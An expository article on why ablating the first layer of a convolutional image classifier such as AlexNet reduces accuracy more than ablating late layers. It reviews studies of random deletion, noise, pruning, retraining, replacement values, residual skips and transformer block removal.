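# Why ablation damages the first layer of a convolutional network more than its late layers

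## What the layers of an image classifier compute and what ablation measures

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Each layer's weights are numbers set by training on labelled pictures. Ablation means removing part of a trained network, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring how much worse the network then performs. Researchers have found that the first layer of an image classifier is the most fragile. Deleting a given share of its filters or weights usually reduces accuracy far more than deleting the same share of a late layer. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017) reports the best-known measurements of this contrast. Proposed explanations include the small number of first-layer filters, the effect of early damage on every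 later layer, the use of a training method called dropout on only some late layers, and the larger size of late layers, which also spread information across more units.

### Filters, feature maps and dense layers

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the network on which Cheney and colleagues made most of their measurements, now known as AlexNet. It assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, after training on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (A top-5 error occurs when the correct label is missing from the network's five likeliest guesses.)

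AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A first-layer filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. A unit that does this is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The filter then moves four pixels along and the layer repeats the calculation with the same 363 weights, until the filter has covered the whole image. The result is a grid of roughly 3,000 numbers, called a feature map, which records where in the image the pattern the filter detects occurs and how strongly. The first layer has 96 filters, so it turns the three colour channels into 96 feature maps.

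Filters in the second layer do the same with feature maps instead of pixels. Each covers a 5 by 5 window across only 48 of the 96 maps, because Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two graphics processors and had some layers take input only from maps on the same processor. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

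The last three layers are dense, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with a separate weight for each connection. "Unit" here means one neuron in a dense layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. The table gives the sizes, excluding biases.

| Layer | Units | Weights per unit | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 | 363 | 34,848 |
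| Convolutional 2 | 256 | 1,200 | 307,200 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 | 2,304 | 884,736 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 | 1,728 | 663,552 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 | 1,728 | 442,368 |
| Dense 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37,748,736 |
| Dense 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Dense 3 (output) | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |

The first layer has less than 0.06% of the network's weights, and the two dense layers of 4,096 units have about 89%. Removing half of a layer's weights therefore deletes about 17,000 weights from the first layer but almost 19 million from the first dense layer.

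### What the units respond to

First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so each filter can be displayed as a small colour picture. When Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed all 96, they saw mostly stripes at various orientations and spacings, which respond to edges and fine texture, and coloured blobs, which respond to colour contrasts. The filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely specific to it, a division that reappeared in every training run. The striped filters resemble Gabor filters, the standard mathematical description of edge-sensitive cells in the visual cortex. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) reproduce the same picture in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, but caution that a number of the 96 look like nothing found in the cortex. "Edge and colour detectors" is a fair label for the layer as a whole but not for every filter in it.

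Later units respond to combinations of these patterns. The second layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that researchers have examined almost unit by unit, contains edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position. The third layer detects tiny curves and corners, and within two more layers units detect circles, fur, the boundaries of objects and, crudely, small heads. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, the activity values mostly no longer correspond to individual pixels. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared pictures by their 4,096 values in that layer and found that the pictures most similar to one of a dog or an elephant showed other dogs or elephants in quite different poses.

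Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured this trend in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. For each unit, they took its mean activity for the category that excites it most, subtracted its mean activity for all other categories, and divided the difference by the sum of the two means. The resulting index runs from 0, for a unit equally active for every category, to 1, for a unit active for only one. The index rose with depth both in a network for ImageNet and in networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

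### Width, dropout and batch normalization

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. AlexNet's hidden layers range in width from 96 to 4,096.

Dropout is a training method that sets the output of randomly chosen units to zero at each step, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. Krizhevsky and colleagues applied it to the two dense layers of 4,096 units each, dropping each unit with probability 0.5, but not to the convolutional layers. After training, they kept all the units active and multiplied their outputs by 0.5.

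Batch normalization dates from 2015, so AlexNet does not have it, but most of the convolutional networks in later ablation work do. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the operation subtracts from each feature map its mean, divides by its standard deviation, both taken over the current batch of training images, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. In use there may be only one image and no batch, so the network falls back on stored averages:

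y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned networks for detecting computer intrusions, gives the usual update rule, in which each stored value moves a tenth of the way towards the batch's value after each training batch. The stored values stay fixed after training, even if someone later deletes half the network.

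A unit is redundant if a linear combination of other units in its layer can reproduce its activity. It is prunable if an experimenter can remove it, adjusting nothing else, without much changing the output. A unit can have either property without the other.

### The choices in an ablation experiment

Deleting 30% of a layer's weights can have quite different effects depending on how the weights are chosen. Cheney and colleagues tried two methods on AlexNet. The first set randomly chosen weights to zero, which removes a little of the input to every unit in the layer. The second set to zero all the weights leading into randomly chosen units, which silences those units and leaves the rest intact. For the same number of deleted weights, silencing whole units did more harm at nearly every setting they tried.

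In a network with batch normalization, setting a filter's weights to zero generally doesn't silence it. The filter's raw output becomes zero, but the formula above turns that zero into the constant β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), which is generally nonzero. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the unit's activity directly instead of changing its weights.

An experimenter can remove one unit at a time to measure what it contributes while all the others are present. In cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes more and more units and plots performance against the fraction removed. This also shows the extent to which units can substitute for each other, and the curve depends on the order of removal. Morcos and colleagues averaged over ten random orders in their main experiments. Cheney and colleagues repeated each random deletion three to five times, always within a single layer.

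Deleting parts of a network at random estimates the effect of losing a typical part. Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller instead look for the parts that matter least, and often delete the weights closest to zero. Saikumar and Varghese (2025) found in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* that random removal reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, far more than removing the smallest weights did. Pruning results are therefore weak evidence of how random damage to a layer affects a network.

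Training a network without a layer measures something different from deleting the layer after training. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet loses only about 2% in accuracy when it is built and trained without one of its middle convolutional layers, so a network can learn to manage without such a layer. When Cheney and colleagues deleted all the weights of any one layer from the trained network, performance fell to chance, which shows that this particular network had come to rely on each of its layers.

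### Lost information and changed scale

Deleting units also reduces the total input to the next layer. Suppose a layer has ten units with an average activity of 2, and a unit in the next layer reads each of them through a weight of 0.3. Its expected input is 10 × 2 × 0.3 = 6, so with a bias of −4 it outputs 2. If five of the ten units are set to zero, the expected input drops to 3, the total with the bias is −1, and the ReLU outputs zero.

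Suppose the ten units were exact copies of each other. The remaining five would then carry all the information the ten did, and doubling their activity would bring the input back to 6 and the output back to 2. If each of the ten had carried something different, doubling would restore the average input but not the missing information. Whatever the weights are, removing units at random with probability p multiplies the input, before the bias is added, by 1 − p on average, so removing half the units still halves it on average. The accuracy measured after such a deletion reflects both the reduced input and any lost information.

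Batch normalization does not correct the change in scale caused by removing weights, because it uses stored averages. Saikumar and Varghese point out that removing weights shrinks the variance of a layer's activity, but the network still divides by the old, larger standard deviation. Their remedy corrects the scale without changing any trainable weights. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 network that had lost 80% of its weights from under 4.1% to 78.9%.

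Results from Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, allow a rough split between damage from wrong scale and damage from lost information. They deleted the smallest 70% of the weights in a ResNet-50, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.33% to 10.87%, about chance. They then re-estimated the stored means and variances on training images, changing nothing else, and accuracy returned to 88.58%. The wrong scale therefore accounted for almost 78 of the 82 points lost. At 90% deletion the same repair reached only 28.04%, but an additional correction to each feature map raised accuracy to 55.59%, so a good part of the loss was still recoverable without retraining. These experiments removed the smallest weights across the whole network, which is gentler than random deletion within one layer, so the proportions may not carry over. But the results make it hard to treat any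 uncorrected accuracy curve as a measure of lost information. Cheney and colleagues left AlexNet's surviving weights unchanged, so their figures include both kinds of damage in unknown proportion.

### Zero, mean and other replacement values

Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting a removed unit to zero did significantly less harm than fixing it at its mean activity, computed separately for each position in the feature map. We would expect the opposite from the example above, where using the mean keeps the next layer's expected input at 6 and removes only the variation from image to image. They used zero in all their other experiments.

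The ReLU is a likely reason. Many of its units output zero much of the time, so the later layers received zeros constantly during training. A unit fixed at its mean instead sends them a weak signal for its pattern at every position of every image, which may never have happened in training.

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many recent vision models, the measured damage can depend heavily on what replaces the ablated part. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied register tokens, extra slots in which a vision model can keep information about the image as a whole. Zeroing them in the model DINOv3 cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their mean left accuracy at 62.1%, and swapping in registers from other images gave a result within a tenth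 of a point of that. The model needed register-like values in those slots, but not values specific to the image. Mean replacement does not simply hide damage, since replacing the classification token, which does carry image-specific information, with either its mean or zeros reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

In both studies, the replacement further from a unit's normal range does more harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead proposes searching for the constant that gives the network the smallest loss. No other constant could avoid the damage that remains, so any extra damage under zero or the mean comes from the choice of replacement value.

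Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the problem with a fixed value in another way. They take two inputs of opposite classes and place every possible replacement on a line, where +1 is the unit's normal activity for the input under test, 0 is the midpoint between its activities for the two inputs, and −1 is its activity for the opposite input. Suppose a unit has activity 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. Zeroing the unit puts it at −2 for the first input, past a full swap, and at +2 for the second, where it exaggerates the unit's normal signal. The same ablation therefore pushes the unit in opposite directions relative to its normal signal, by amounts that neither the data set nor the experimenter determined. Ahmad and colleagues worked with language models, but the geometry is the same for any unit.

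How much the replacement value matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *Beyond Importance* (2026) treats mean replacement as gentler than zero replacement, but both identified the same component as most important in GPT-2 small, an early language model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared removing a few components of a transformer with keeping only those few and replacing everything else. Changing the replacement value shifted the score by seven points when the few components were removed and by thirty when only they were kept. In the second case, 33% of predictions were preserved with zeros and 3% with values from another input. This suggests caution in interpreting the far end of a cumulative ablation curve, where most of a layer has been replaced.

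The choice between zero and the mean hardly seems to matter when the ablated weights are scattered. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found nearly identical effects in a small Gemma language model from setting weights to zero and setting them to the average of their matrix, because that average is close to zero. AlexNet's first-layer filters pass through a ReLU and routinely output zero, so zero is a less suspect choice in the AlexNet measurements than in the register tokens. The measurements could still be biased if zero were a more natural value in one layer than in another, and the comparison by Morcos and colleagues does not break its results down by layer.

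## How much damage ablation does at each depth

Cheney and colleagues tested a publicly available copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The intact network had a top-5 accuracy of 0.791 on the validation images, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. In preliminary runs they damaged all the layers at once, but they switched to damaging one at a time because the layers differed so much in sensitivity.

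### Random deletion in AlexNet

Deleting a random half of the first layer's weights reduced accuracy from 0.791 to 0.269, a loss of 66% of the original score. Accuracy was 0.607 after the same deletion in the second layer, and at least 0.708 after it in the third, fourth or fifth, a loss of no more than about 10.5%. Deleting 30% of the first layer's weights reduced accuracy more than deleting 70% from any of the last three convolutional layers. The first two dense layers were the most robust. Deleting up to 80% of the weights in either one reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Deleting about 17,000 weights from the first layer reduced accuracy far more than deleting 30 million from the first dense layer.

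Deleting whole filters did more damage. Deleting 30% of the first-layer filters (about 29 of 96) cut the network's accuracy by over 70%, to below 0.24. Deleting half of them cut it by over 95%, to below 0.04.

The shape of the accuracy curve also differs between layers. In the second to fifth layers, accuracy fell from 0.791 to chance in almost a straight line as Cheney and colleagues deleted more filters (r² = 0.963, where 1 would be a perfect line), so deleting half the filters in one of these layers removes roughly half the accuracy. These layers tolerate filter deletion better than the first, but they are not robust to it. In the first layer, a straight line fits less well (r² = 0.715) because accuracy drops steeply with the first few deletions and then levels off near its minimum.

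When scattered weights are deleted, the shapes of the damage curves are reversed. Performance falls roughly in a straight line as the first layer loses weights (r² = 0.930), but for later convolutional layers it holds up until a large share of the weights is missing and then collapses (r² = 0.553). How much more fragile the first layer appears therefore depends on how much of each layer the experimenter deletes. The gap is wide at 50% and disappears at 100%, where deleting any of the layers reduces performance to chance.

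These figures are averages over three to five runs of random deletion, and Cheney and colleagues compared the runs with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. With three runs on each side, the usual approximation to this test can't give a p-value below 0.0495. A difference that barely passes the 0.05 threshold may therefore mean only that the two sets of three runs did not overlap, so the sizes of the gaps are better evidence than the p-values. Every run damaged the same trained AlexNet, so the spread between runs reflects which weights were deleted and doesn't include variation between trained networks.

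### Noise instead of deletion

In a third test, Cheney and colleagues added a random number to every weight in a layer rather than deleting any. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation set as a multiple of that of the layer's own weights. This scaling matters because the weights of the first convolutional layer are spread about 24 times as widely as those of the first dense layer, so noise of one fixed size would have been far larger relative to the dense layer's weights.

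At a multiple of 1, noise in any layer after the second caused a drop of less than 6%. Earlier convolutional layers were again more sensitive than later ones, although this order did not hold among the last few. Noise that averages zero makes the next layer's input more variable but leaves its expected value before the ReLU unchanged. The first layer was still the most fragile, so its fragility under ablation cannot be due only to shrinkage of the next layer's input.

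The noise test showed a similar overall trend on VGG-16, a 2014 network with 13 convolutional and three dense layers. Every layer after the first one in the third block lost less than 5.03% at a multiple of 1 and no more than 23.9% at a multiple of 2. The network's second layer, block1_conv2, was an exception to the trend, losing only 3.56% and 15.3% at those multiples.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, had already found that the same layer tolerates pruning well. They pruned VGG-16 by repeatedly deleting the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. They could discard 78% of the weights in this second layer without loss of accuracy in the finished network, a larger share than in any other convolutional layer. They discarded only 42% in the first. A layer right next to the input can therefore be unusually tolerant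 of two quite different kinds of damage.

### A step after the first layer

Han and colleagues also pruned AlexNet one layer at a time. They found that the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive and that the dense layers were less sensitive than the convolutional ones. They then pruned the whole network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. The table shows the share of weights they kept in each layer alongside the random deletions by Cheney and colleagues.

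| AlexNet layer | Top-5 accuracy after random loss of half the weights | Weights kept after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 0.269 | 84% |
| Convolutional 2 | 0.607 | 38% |
| Convolutional 3 | at least 0.708 | 35% |
| Convolutional 4 | at least 0.708 | 37% |
| Convolutional 5 | at least 0.708 | 37% |
| Dense 1 | above 0.74 | 9% |
| Dense 2 | above 0.74 | 9% |

The last column is not fully independent evidence of sensitivity, because Han and colleagues chose a gentler threshold for the layers that had proved more sensitive. But in both columns the big change comes right after the first layer, and the third, fourth and fifth layers are hard to tell apart. In AlexNet, robustness seems to rise in two steps, one after the first layer and one at the dense layers, rather than steadily with depth.

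Morcos and colleagues found supporting evidence in other architectures. They removed one unit at a time and measured the effect on test loss, the quantity that training minimises, computed on new images. Removing units from early layers did more harm than removing them from late layers in all three of their networks: a dense network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They report the direction of the difference but not the average for each layer.

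The comparison is also per unit, not per share of a layer. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last, so removing one map deletes 1/64 of the first layer but 1/512 of the last. Removing a first-layer map would therefore do more harm even if removing equal shares of the two layers did equal harm. The digit network doesn't have this problem, because both hidden layers had 128 units in this experiment. It also has no convolutional filters, so the extra harm from early damage does not depend on convolution.

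### Networks in which a later layer is the most fragile

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found the worst damage near the other end of a network. They used a version of VGG-19 with 16 convolutional layers and batch normalization, trained on ImageNet. For each filter in a layer, they deleted that filter and the ones most similar to it, up to a fixed share of the layer, then averaged the results.

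Deleting 10% of a layer reduced accuracy much more for the layers numbered 33 and 46 than for any others. The numbers appear to come from the software's list of all the network's operations, including normalization and pooling, which would make these the eleventh and fifteenth convolutional layers. At 25%, these two stood out less because deletions in several earlier layers reduced accuracy much more than at 10%. For layer 40, the thirteenth convolutional layer by the same count, the increase hardly affected accuracy.

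How the filters were chosen may explain part of the disagreement with AlexNet. Random deletion usually leaves some filters that resemble a deleted one, whereas deleting similar filters together also removes those most likely to substitute for it. In a small digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found that removing some pairs of units together did more harm than the sum of removing each alone, as we would expect if each could partly compensate for the other. A late layer with many near-duplicates could therefore seem robust to random deletion but fragile when similar filters are deleted together.

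Batch normalization may also contribute to the difference. Meyes and colleagues describe ablating a filter by setting its incoming weights and biases to zero, after which batch normalization generally makes the filter's output constant. If those constants were unusually far from normal activity in layers 33 and 46, they would account for some of the damage there. They suggest instead that features in these two layers, unlike those in the less sensitive layers, have no duplicates in other layers, but they did not test this. Neither the grouping nor the constants explain why these two layers in particular stand out.

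A layer's average also hides large differences between its units. Removing one of the 20 units in the digit classifier's first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4.

### Pruning on a simpler task

The first layer is not always the most sensitive to pruning. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), Li, Kadav and colleagues trained VGG-16 on the small images of CIFAR-10, then removed the filters with the smallest total absolute weight from one layer at a time. The first layer was more robust than the next few.

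The paper gives two reasons. First, CIFAR-10 is a simple data set, and the network learns fewer useful first-layer filters from it than from ImageNet. Second, after losing 80% of its 64 filters, the first layer still has 12, more than the three colour channels it receives. The same cut in the second layer reduces 64 incoming maps to 12 outgoing ones, which may discard a lot of information.

The late layers remained very tolerant. In this network, which Li and colleagues had trained without dropout, each layer with 512 filters could lose at least 60% of them without affecting accuracy. Their results fit the broad contrast between early and late layers, except that the most sensitive layers were the ones just after the first rather than the first itself.

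The first layers can be sensitive to pruning even on a simple data set. *Efficient Hardware Realization of Convolutional Neural Networks using Intra-Kernel Regular Pruning* (2018) also used CIFAR-10, with a smaller network modelled on VGG-16 that has six convolutional layers, and reports that accuracy suffered most from pruning the first two stages. Either the network or the pruning method could explain why this result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who removed whole filters rather than weights inside them.

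Pruning is a slightly different test from random ablation because it removes the weakest filters first, meaning those with the smallest total weight. A layer's sensitivity to pruning therefore depends partly on how many weak filters it has. Li and colleagues found that the layers that tolerated pruning were those whose filters differed widely in total weight, and such layers contain many weak filters. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing the weakest filters did less harm than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer when 90% of the filters were removed.

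### What retraining changes

Most pruning studies retrain the network after deleting parts of it. The surviving weights can then adjust, so the final accuracy measures what the smaller network can learn to do, not how much the original network relied on the missing parts. Han and colleagues found that without retraining, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when about a third of its connections were left, whereas with repeated pruning and retraining it held until about a tenth were left. Li and colleagues could safely remove at least 60% of the filters in the 512-filter layers of their CIFAR-10 network without retraining, and almost 90% with it.

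Retraining can also restore accuracy after damage to a very sensitive layer. Meyes and colleagues deleted a quarter of the filters in layer 33 or layer 46 of VGG-19, the two most fragile layers in their tests, and then retrained the network with part of it frozen. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was back within one percentage point of its original value. They repeated the deletion and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were missing, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original. So a large immediate drop in accuracy is poor evidence that the task requires all of a layer's filters.

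Even after retraining, a pruned network benefits from the weights learned in its original training. Li and colleagues pruned ResNet-56, a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10, and retrained it to an error of 6.94%. When they trained a network of the same reduced size from scratch, its error was 8.69%.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, went further and removed whole layers before training began. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1%. They trained other versions from scratch with some layers missing:

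| Layers left out | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| Dense 2 | 18.4% |
| Convolutional 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| Dense 1 and 2 | 22.4% |
| Convolutional 3 and 4, dense 1 and 2 | 50.1% |

The two hidden dense layers contain most of the network's weights, yet leaving both out added only 4.3 percentage points of error. Leaving out two convolutional layers added 4.0 points. Leaving out all four layers added 32 points, about four times the sum of the separate effects. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any individual section.

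These results are compatible with the drop to chance when any one of these layers is deleted from a trained AlexNet, because a network trained without a layer learns to classify without it. They show that AlexNet's later layers are partly dispensable, but not whether its first layer is less dispensable, because Zeiler and Fergus did not train a version without the first or second layer.

### Bypassing a block in a residual network

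In AlexNet and VGG, everything the output layer receives has passed through every earlier layer. A residual network provides a way around. Its layers form blocks, and a skip connection carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output:

y = x + f(x)

Here x is the block's input, f(x) is the output of its layers, and y is the input to the next block. Bypassing the block removes f(x), so y = x.

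Suppose a feature map has the value 5 at some position and a residual block adds 0.3 to it. The next block normally receives 5.3. If we bypass the first block, the next one receives 5, so only the change is lost. If we instead delete a filter in AlexNet whose output at some position is 5, the whole signal from that filter is lost and the next layer receives 0.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared the effect of removing layers from a VGG network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. The VGG network had 15 layers with 128 channels each, and deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks. Bypassing a single block had a modest effect if the block shrank the feature maps and no noticeable effect otherwise.

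Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Bypassing one block leaves half of them, 2ⁿ⁻¹, open. A plain network has only one path through its layers, and deleting any layer breaks it. The count alone does not explain why half the paths are enough, since the closed ones could have carried something essential. So they also bypassed many blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number bypassed, as it does when one removes networks from a group that votes on the answer. With ten of the 54 blocks bypassed, the error was still only around 20%.

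The first convolutional layer of a residual network comes before the first block, so there is no skip connection around it. Results for ablating "early blocks" therefore don't measure the damage from ablating this layer.

In the ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 networks that Li and colleagues pruned, deeper layers were more sensitive to pruning than earlier ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. For one version of ResNet-56, they removed 60% of the filters from the layers they pruned in the first of its three stages, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. In ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet, the first and last blocks of each stage were more sensitive than those in between.

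In these tests they pruned only the first layer inside each block, which damages f(x) but leaves x intact. ResNet-34 was more sensitive when they pruned its second layers together with the matching maps in the skip connections, which also removes part of x. This fits the explanation that an intact skip connection protects the network from much of the damage inside a block.

### Early blocks in transformers

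Transformers also have skip connections, so researchers can bypass their blocks in the same way. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) does this systematically for VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω, three models that work out camera positions and a scene's three-dimensional shape from several pictures. The largest part of each model is an aggregator, a stack of 36 or 48 transformer blocks that combines information within and between pictures.

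Zhang and colleagues bypassed every possible run of consecutive blocks in each aggregator, from a single block to the whole stack, producing 3,018 versions. They scored each version on seven measures of error, using indoor and outdoor scenes. Removing long runs of early blocks or shorter runs near the end did little harm. Removing the blocks in between did more harm. This pattern held for all three models on all four data sets.

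They then removed blocks permanently and fitted simple linear corrections to compensate, without retraining the whole model. Removing 18 of VGGT-Ω's 48 blocks raised its average error in absolute camera position only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. The error rose more in VGGT, from 0.90 to 1.12 metres, after they removed just ten of its 48 blocks.

In language models, by contrast, researchers have more often found removable blocks in the middle and late layers. Zhang and colleagues note that this pattern can change with the criterion used to choose the blocks. In some image transformers, the deeper blocks produce very similar representations. This similarity might suggest that the blocks are removable but does not prove it, and it varies with architecture and training.

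The VGGT result is not a clear counterexample to the fragility of early layers, because the aggregator's first block receives the output of a whole vision transformer rather than pixels. *VGGT* (2025) describes how the model first passes each picture through DINO, a pretrained image encoder, to turn it into tokens, the lists of numbers that a transformer processes. *DINOv3* (2025) specifies that this encoder starts from DINOv2 and continues to change while VGGT trains. VGGT-Ω also has such an encoder before its aggregator, but starts from the newer DINOv3, according to *VGGT-Ω* (2026).

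Zhang and colleagues kept the image encoder intact in every test, so the early blocks they could remove are early only within the aggregator. AlexNet's first layer corresponds to the start of the encoder, where the model first turns pixels into features.

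## Why a lost first-layer filter has few substitutes

One explanation for the first layer's fragility is that it has few filters. In AlexNet, only the first layer receives pixels, so later layers can use only the information its filters pass on. It has 96 filters, fewer than any later layer. The network applies each filter across the whole image, so deleting one for fine vertical stripes removes that measurement everywhere. Each second-layer filter takes input from only 48 of the 96 first-layer filters, so any that used the deleted filter loses one of its 48 inputs.

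Edges and colours also matter to many categories. In *DeepTracker* (2018), researchers followed a ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet and looked for moments when its answers for many images of one category flipped between right and wrong. They checked which filters had changed most at those moments. Large changes in early filters generally coincided with flips in more categories than large changes in late filters did. One group of first-layer filters was linked to many categories whose pictures contained large areas of blue sky or sea, while a group near the end of the network was linked to only three categories. These are correlations, but we would expect them if many categories share the early filters.

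### Two readings of the ablation curves

Cheney and colleagues suggest that first-layer filters are "codependent", so that a filter without its partners gives the next layers little information. They infer this from the curve for removing whole filters, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. Their results from deleting scattered weights led them to suggest that the first layer, which receives only pixels, may also lack redundant inputs. A unit in a later layer may receive the same information through several inputs, so it can lose some of them with little harm.

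Both suggestions are interpretations of ablation curves, and Cheney and colleagues did not test either with a controlled experiment. The curve for whole filters could bend even if the filters were not codependent. Suppose each deletion makes the network fail on 5% of the images it still classifies correctly, regardless of which filters were deleted earlier. The first deletion then lowers accuracy by 5% of its original value, but the 48th lowers it by less than 0.5% of that value, because the network by then classifies few images correctly.

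*Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017) provides somewhat better evidence that a filter's importance depends on which other filters remain. At each step, Abbasi-Asl and Yu tried removing each remaining filter in a layer in turn, deleted the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and then measured the others again. In the examples they tried, ranking the filters once and removing several of the lowest together gave worse networks. However, they give no figures for this comparison and do not say whether the effect is stronger in the first layer.

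Pixels are partly redundant because neighbouring ones usually have similar values, so a filter could estimate a missing pixel quite well from those around it. But an edge filter subtracts some pixels from others, so it is sensitive to a missing weight even when the pixels are nearly identical.

### What a missing weight does to an edge filter

A filter with the four weights (−1, −1, +1, +1) detects a change from dark on the left to bright on the right. On a uniform patch of brightness 100, its output is −100 − 100 + 100 + 100 = 0. If we delete one of the negative weights, the output becomes −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the filter signals an edge where there is none.

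| Patch | Intact filter | One negative weight deleted | One positive weight deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, brightness 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 (−100 before the ReLU) |
| Uniform, brightness 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 (−160 before the ReLU) |
| Edge from 80 to 120 | 80 | 160 | 0 (−40 before the ReLU) |

Removing a negative weight makes the filter give the same output for the edge as for a uniform patch of brightness 160, while removing a positive weight makes it miss this edge altogether.

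The example depends on the weights summing to zero, a property some designers build into their filters. *Model-based learning of local image features for unsupervised texture segmentation* (2017) requires it because such filters ignore the average brightness of a patch, which can change with the lighting. AlexNet's first layer seems to have learned something similar. In Cheney and colleagues' weight statistics, the mean of the layer's 34,848 weights is less than 0.01% of their standard deviation, compared with about 9% in the fifth convolutional layer. The mean is for the whole layer, though, so individual filters could still have positive or negative sums that cancel out.

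This is an inference from arithmetic, since Cheney and colleagues measured only the network's accuracy, not what its damaged filters responded to. We can estimate the effect in a real filter, which has 363 weights with a standard deviation of about 0.056. If the weights sum to zero and we delete a random half, the remaining weights will typically sum to about ±√(363 × 0.25) × 0.056 ≈ ±0.53. AlexNet subtracts the average training image from each input, so a uniform patch 50 levels brighter than average would shift the output by about 27. The layer's average bias of −0.48 is far too small to cancel this shift, but the shift is only about 3% of the intact filter's output for a perfectly matching pattern of the same strength. Real patches rarely match a filter so well, so the shift could still matter, but the effect is much weaker than in the four-weight example.

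False edges cannot be the main reason the first layer is fragile, because silencing a whole filter produces none, yet it did more harm than deleting the same number of scattered weights.

### Filters with opposite signs

Many first-layer filters have a near-opposite in the same layer, with dark and bright reversed. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) measured this in AlexNet. Each filter was scaled to length 1 and paired with the filter that gave the lowest cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for identical filters to −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer, most of these similarities were clearly negative, while those for random filters were only slightly below zero. The difference between trained and random filters shrank in deeper layers.

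Shang and colleagues describe the pairs of opposite filters as a form of redundancy, which is accurate before the ReLU but not after it. If one filter's output is x, the other's is −x, which adds no new information. The ReLU leaves only max(x, 0) from the first filter and max(−x, 0) from the second. At most one of these is above zero at any position, and neither can be calculated from the other.

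After the ReLU, the filter (−1, −1, +1, +1) gives 80 for an edge from 80 to 120 and 0 for an edge from 120 to 80. The opposite filter does the reverse. If we delete the opposite filter, the remaining one gives 0 for both a bright-to-dark edge and a blank patch, so its output doesn't distinguish them. In InceptionV1, some second-layer units combine opposite filters to detect an edge whichever side is darker. Deleting one of the two filters would leave such a unit responding to only half of its edges, which is one form that codependence could take.

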